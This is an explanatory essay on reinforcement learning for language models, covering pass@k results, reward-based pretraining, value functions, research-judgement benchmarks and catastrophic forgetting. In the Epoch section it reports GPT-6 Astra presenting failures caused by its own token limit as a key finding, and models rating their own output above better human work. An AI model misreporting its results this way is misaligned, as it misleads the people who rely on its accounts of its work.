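A model can improve on pass@1 while getting worse on pass@$k$ for large $k$. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts before training. After training, it solves eight of them in 60% of attempts and never solves the other two.

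| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt, the trained models did better on every mathematics benchmark. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts.

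Lucky guesses could produce the same result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 that it got right less than 5% of the time, with sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 such problems, 23 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The researchers also found that the base models were already reasonably likely to produce the reasoning that the trained models wrote. They concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce and, as it went on, reduced the range of problems they could solve. Training models to imitate a stronger model's solutions did widen that range.

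Pass@k fairly measures what a model can do with a perfect checker and plenty of time, but it can understate the importance of reliability and is a poor guide to how well the model serves someone who needs one good answer. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task, on average, once in ten billion attempts. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will complete the task about 90% of the time. The model could already do each step occasionally, but for practical purposes its ability to do the whole task is new.

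Failure on this measure also does not prove that a model can't find a solution. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. R1-Zero's training included about 5.3 million attempts, enough to find and reinforce solutions too rare to appear in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues tested the training methods of early 2025 and suggest that longer training, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, might give a different result. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported a different result in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and periodically replaced the reference copy, as DeepSeek had done. The trained model stayed ahead of the original over a wide range of $k$ and solved some problems that the original had failed at every attempt.

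*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same argument for training that follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. A sequence from easy to hard could matter because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a group of 16 attempts will almost certainly contain no success. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to 1%, about 15% of groups will contain at least one.

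Both sides may be right about their own experiments. Short training on a narrow set of problems mostly makes solutions the model could already produce more reliable. Longer and better-planned training can build on those skills to reach solutions the original model would almost never have produced.

### Rewarding a model from the start

If imitation limits what a model will try later, developers could train with reward earlier. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) suspect that next-token prediction leaves a model in a "local minimum", where it relies on surface patterns and later practice can't change that. They would rather train a model on reward from scratch.

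Their main evidence is a comparison on a 9×9 Go board, a smaller and better controlled version of the one between AlphaGo and its successors. One program learned only from reward. Others first copied games by the top 100 human players and then trained on reward, with a penalty for departing from what they had copied. The reward-only program won 100% of its games against a program that only imitated, 66% against one that imitated and then trained on reward with a weak penalty, and 92% against one trained the same way with a stronger penalty.

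The penalty seems to explain much of this. Han and colleagues acknowledge that without it, and with unlimited training, both kinds of program could end up with the same policy. They argue that developers can't generally drop the penalty for language models, because without it the models would learn to get high rewards for gibberish. That is a real danger with a learned reward model, but it seems manageable with a verifier, since Yuan and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their PPO experiments.

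The same group also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about perpendicular vectors. Reinforcement learning alone raised its test score from 89% to 93%. When the model first imitated example answers, it scored only 80% after reinforcement learning. The examples gave only the answers, so the model had stopped working through the problem and reinforcement learning had little reasoning to improve. This is a good argument against examples that leave out the reasoning, but it doesn't test the proposal to replace ordinary pretraining, because both versions started from it.

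Replacing pretraining would be very hard because a network with random weights, choosing from around 40,000 tokens, would almost never write anything that earned a reward. Han and colleagues suggest starting with artificial puzzles that use only a few symbols and gradually moving to natural language. They acknowledge that the training would be expensive and that skills learned on the puzzles might not transfer.

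Wu and colleagues varied the reward implicit in cross-entropy during pretraining, so that some models spread their probability over more tokens and others concentrated it on fewer. The more concentrated models did better after reinforcement learning, which is some evidence against keeping the distribution broad beforehand. Early concentration seems to help if the favored tokens are mostly good ones.

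Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a less drastic proposal that keeps the human text but changes how the model learns from it. The model reads part of a text, reasons about what comes next, and then predicts it. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. Any text can therefore supply graded problems without anyone writing the answers.

Despite its title, "Reinforcement Pre-Training" started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1. It used GRPO to train the model to predict difficult tokens in the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. The trained model predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting in the usual way. The next table shows scores on 200 separate reasoning problems, before and after a further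 round of ordinary graded practice.

| Model | Before graded practice | After graded practice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| More next-token prediction on the same text | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | 56.3% | 58.3% |

Imitation does very badly in the middle row, probably because the text contained none of the long reasoning that the model had learned to write, and copying it damaged that habit. The method's lead over the original model is a fairer measure, but five or six points on 200 problems could partly be luck. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model makes eight attempts at each chosen token, and each attempt can run to thousands of tokens of reasoning.

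Rewards based on a known text can also fail when the model gives that text too low a probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses methods that reward a line of reasoning according to how probable it makes the reference answer. If that probability starts near zero, rewarding the probability itself teaches the model nothing. Rewarding its logarithm gives a much larger reward for the same improvement. Reasoning that raises the probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds only about 0.0001 to the probability, but 4.6 to its logarithm.

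Rewarding a model for predicting text meets some of Sutton's demands for learning from experience. The model tries different lines of reasoning, sees which ones work, and has a definite right answer to check against. But Sutton also objected that in next-token prediction, a prediction doesn't influence what comes next. That objection still applies, because the text is the same whatever the model does. If the text's author made a mistake, the model is rewarded for predicting the mistake.

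The answer also depends on what the model predicts from the text. A model that predicts a thermometer reading in a laboratory report checks its reasoning against a real event, although somebody else did the experiment. If it predicts an author's opinion, it checks its reasoning only against what the author thinks. In Silver and Sutton's terms, the first is closer to a reward for consequences and the second to a reward for agreeing with an expert. The model doesn't choose an experiment in either case, so it gains experience of reasoning but not of acting.

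### Using reward without predicting it

People who argue about whether language models need a value function often conflate practice, reward and the prediction of reward. The main training methods combine these differently.

| Method | Learns from its own attempts | Uses reward for outcomes | Learns a value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | No | No | No |
| DAgger | Yes | No | No |
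| GRPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evidence that reward helps therefore doesn't show that a value function helps. Chu and colleagues used PPO, which trains a critic, so their experiment doesn't show whether a method without one would have coped as well with the changed rules. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, which has no critic. For each, they measured how far the trained model's score on a single attempt fell below the base model's score with 256 attempts. The gap was large for all six and varied little between them, so having a critic did little to narrow it in those experiments.

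Foster and colleagues do describe a case in which value estimates greatly reduce the data a learner needs. The task has only two steps, but the expert's behaviour is so complicated that copying it takes a huge number of demonstrations, even for a learner that can practise and ask the expert what to do. A learner that practises and is told how good the expert considers each action can learn the task in a handful of attempts, because it can choose a good action without reproducing the expert's habits. Adding the same values to recorded demonstrations doesn't help. The example is artificial, and the expert supplies accurate values, whereas a language model's critic has to learn them from the results of the model's own attempts.

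## Can models judge and learn from long tasks that nobody grades?

A language model may work for hours on research or software before anyone looks at the result, so it has to notice for itself when an approach is failing. When people say that models lack a value function, they have in mind both this ability and the ability to learn something lasting from the failure, but a model could have the first without the second.

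### Choosing experiments

Research is a good test of judgement because many ideas fail and each one takes time to try. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts direct experiments on eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent wrote the code, ran it and reported a score, and the model chose what to try next. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours. The 24 experts, at least two per problem, had the same coding agent and limits, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

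Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computation a model and an expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert reached their final score after 40 hours of computation and the model passed it after 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt at each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' runs cost $9,123.

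The 2.3 measures speed, so it doesn't mean the model's final results were 2.3 times as good. *TasteVal* calculates it as the geometric mean of the multipliers for individual problems, which often differed by orders of magnitude. A model that was 20 times as efficient as the expert on one problem and a quarter as efficient on another would average about 2.2.

Still, a model has to respond sensibly to results to do this well. Older models such as o1 often found one solution that worked and then only adjusted its settings. Newer ones keep finding improvements for longer. After 30 hours of computation, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved on their best submission, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1.

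### Hiding the score

All of these models could see a score after each experiment, and the score was a good guide to the final mark. Researchers rarely have such a score in real research, so Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems in which the model never saw one. The model knew there was a hidden test but not what it measured.

Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with scores, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with experts who worked without them.

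The models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly.

So a model without a grade has to choose a substitute for the reward before it can estimate how well it is doing. Opus 4.5 could have judged its progress perfectly by its own test and still have been working towards the wrong goal. A better value function wouldn't have corrected that, because it would have predicted the wrong reward more accurately.

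### Luck and stubbornness

Even a visible score can mislead. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good versions of a method, and chance moves each score by about a point (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring version will look about 1.5 points better than it is. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts measured this random variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

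Fable 5.1 also rarely gave up on an idea partway through. It tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time, and it usually cancelled only when something had broken. This looks like the failing Sutskever described, in which a model carries on because it gets no signal that its approach is unpromising.

But a change in how the model worked partly fixed this. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment was running. It commonly began to predict numerical results before they arrived and to list the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The behaviour is more informative than the score because it shows that Opus 5.0 could already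 set itself a stopping rule, with no critic and no change to its weights, though it seems not to have done so by default.

### Predicting what will happen

Sutton told Patel that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. *TasteVal* includes a fairly direct test of this. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and asked models to predict each experiment's score from its description and the run's previous results. They divided each error by the average change between the run's earlier scores. If scores had been moving by 3 points at a time, a prediction off by 3 points counted as an error of 1. They capped errors at 2 so that a few very bad predictions wouldn't dominate.

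Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61. Because training involves chance, even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average would have had an error of at least about 0.21. The best models' error was halfway between the two.

This is real but limited knowledge of how experiments will turn out, and it is hard to reconcile with Sutton's description. The leading models had also practised on rewarded tasks, so we can't tell from this test how much of the knowledge came from text. In Sutton's four-part agent, this ability would belong more to the transition model than to the value function.

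### When colleagues do the marking

The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its staff's work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its daily work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An employee who handed in such work would have had to redo or revise it.

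An outside score can prevent mistakes like one GPT-6 Astra made while running a pilot experiment on other models. It gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra noticed these failures but attributed them to the models' abilities instead of the token limit, and presented them as a key finding.

The next round included newer models and had the same result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, fell short. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

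A model that overrates its own drafts will stop revising too early. If developers used its ratings as rewards, training would reinforce whatever it already does.

Models are also imperfect judges of work they have no stake in. Anthropic tested them with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, by asking them to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree on 77%. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers could discuss their judgements and revise them. Those judgements are also opinions, and nobody ran the proposed studies to see which worked, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right.

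### Why the results need not conflict

Opus 5.5 beat experts in *TasteVal*, but models at least as capable couldn't meet an ordinary employee's standard at Epoch. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. *TasteVal* gave the model a reliable score within minutes of each experiment and dozens of hours to try again, so a poor first idea did little harm. At Epoch, a model had to judge its own draft and could stop at the first one.

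The two studies also measure different things. A model can reach an expert's score in half the time while making mistakes an editor would reject. Originality, which Epoch found lacking, gave nobody an advantage in *TasteVal*. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions that models chose as final, and it found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the experts' final submissions either.

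In both studies, the model was better at producing results than at deciding what they meant. Fable 5.1 mistook luck for improvement in one, and GPT-6 Astra mistook a fault in its own set-up for a discovery in the other.

### Work that people choose to hand over

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often agents finish, without help, the tasks its researchers delegate to them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

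These are large gains on the kind of task where weak credit assignment should hurt performance. But researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Suppose agents always finish 60% of one sort of task and 10% of another. If the easier sort grew from 26% of all tasks to 72%, the overall completion rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The change in tasks probably explains only part of the actual gains, since the models did improve over those months.

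Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Checking a training run means judging partway through whether it is going well. Agents can evidently do this fairly often when they are assigned to. Fable 5.1 seldom did it with its own experiments, perhaps because its task was to get a high score.

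People still set OpenAI's priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, according to the September instalment of the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for the November instalment criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". But they credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with helping to generate key insights behind the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

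### Where a lesson is kept

Sutton's complaint that nothing surprises a language model is really about learning, and the answer depends on where a system stores what it learns.

Within a single task, a model keeps what it learns in its prompt. Llama changed its play in Demircan and colleagues' game when the rewards changed unexpectedly, and *TasteVal* shows the same kind of learning over days of work. Every score reached the model as text, and its later experiments were better than its earlier ones even though its weights never changed. At this scale, Sutton's claim is false in any ordinary sense of "surprise". But each model made six separate attempts at each problem. Opus 5.5 started each new attempt without anything it had worked out before, whereas a human expert would have started the second attempt knowing what had failed in the first.

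An agent can carry a lesson further by writing notes. If it notes in a file that a client rejects proposals without a cost table, and reads the file a month later, it will behave differently because of its earlier experience. To an outside observer, this can look just like a change of policy. Notes work well for facts and rules, but much less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Reading a list of past mistakes doesn't make someone a good driver, and an experienced researcher who sees trouble in the shape of a graph may not be able to explain how.

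Notes also preserve mistakes. If GPT-6 Astra had written down its "finding" about models that return no answer, a later session could have planned a month of work around it. TD learning has some protection against this, because each new outcome moves a wrong estimate closer to the truth. A wrong note stays unchanged until someone questions it, and a model that struggles to interpret its results may not do so.

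Sutton means the third kind, a change to the weights, and here he is right about most deployed models. He isn't right about all of them. The company Cursor makes a programming tool whose language model suggests edits as people type. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), it describes training that model on whether users accept its suggestions and releasing new versions throughout the day. To see how such a reward works, suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth

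$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should speak only when the chance is above 25%. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

This is learning from the consequences of deployment, starting from a language model. But users give enormous numbers of verdicts, each within seconds, so there is hardly any future reward to predict. At the other extreme, Sutton's founder waits ten years for one payoff.

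### Why developers don't just keep training

If surprises should change a model's weights, developers could train it continually on everything it sees. But this training risks damaging what the model already knows, as ordinary next-token training damaged the reasoning model in Dong and colleagues' experiment. Researchers call this loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting.

The type of training affects how much a model forgets. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared imitation with reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor* (2025). When both had taught a model a new task equally well, reinforcement learning had preserved more of its earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the new policy had moved from the old one on the new task, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

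$$D = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the model gives one 20% of the time and the other 1%. Practice will mostly reinforce the common answer, because it turns up twenty times as often. If the model ends up always giving that answer, its divergence from the original model is 1.6. If it instead copies a teacher who always gives the rare answer, the divergence is 4.6. Learning from its own attempts therefore tends to change a model less than copying somebody else's. This supports Sutton, but the argument is about practice and reward and doesn't require a value function.

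A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained an image network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. With standard training, its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers.

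A remedy called continual backpropagation adds one step to ordinary training. The program keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the rest of the network, based on how active the unit is and how strong its outgoing connections are. Every so often it replaces a few of the least useful units with new random ones. Each new unit starts with outgoing connections of zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and the program protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning new tasks well.

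The test used small networks and measured how well they learned each new task, so it gives little evidence about whether they remembered the old ones. An agent that works for years needs to do both, and Sutton's OaK design depends on networks that can, which don't exist yet. This obstacle would remain even if language models had perfect value functions, because a TD error is only useful if the network can learn from it without forgetting what it already knows.

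### Which failures would a value function cure?

The ability to judge unfinished work would help an agent most by letting it drop hopeless ideas early. Suppose an agent has 40 hours, each experiment takes four, and half of its ideas are hopeless. If it runs every experiment to the end, it completes ten, five of them worthwhile. If it can recognise a hopeless idea after an hour, the average experiment takes 2.5 hours, so it completes eight worthwhile ones. Even if it also wrongly abandoned a fifth of its good ideas after an hour, it would still complete about seven.

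GPT-6 Astra's token-budget mistake is different. An accurate value estimate might have fallen when runs began to come back empty, alerting GPT-6 Astra that something was wrong. But it couldn't have told from a single number whether the fault lay in the models or in the set-up. For that, it needed to understand its own experiment better. Mistaking luck for improvement is similar, since repeating the experiment addresses that mistake more directly than predicting the result does.

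Memory explains the failures that recur from one session to the next. The choice of reward explains others, including Opus 4.5's misleading tests and perhaps the chart that Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to design. Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 had seen many examples of Epoch's style but still put too much information in the chart for it to communicate well. If its standard for a good chart is that it includes everything, even an excellent value function would only help it produce overcrowded charts more efficiently.

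Training a value function would also take many graded attempts. The critic that Li, Li and colleagues used in place of a verifier needed more than half a million. If each of Epoch's six models had tried each of the 11 tasks once, there would have been only 66 graded attempts, and people had to do the grading by hand. A value function for work like this would therefore have to generalise mainly from tasks that are easy to grade, or from what people have written about how such projects turn out. Its quality would depend on the ability to generalise, which Sutskever considers the more fundamental thing models lack.
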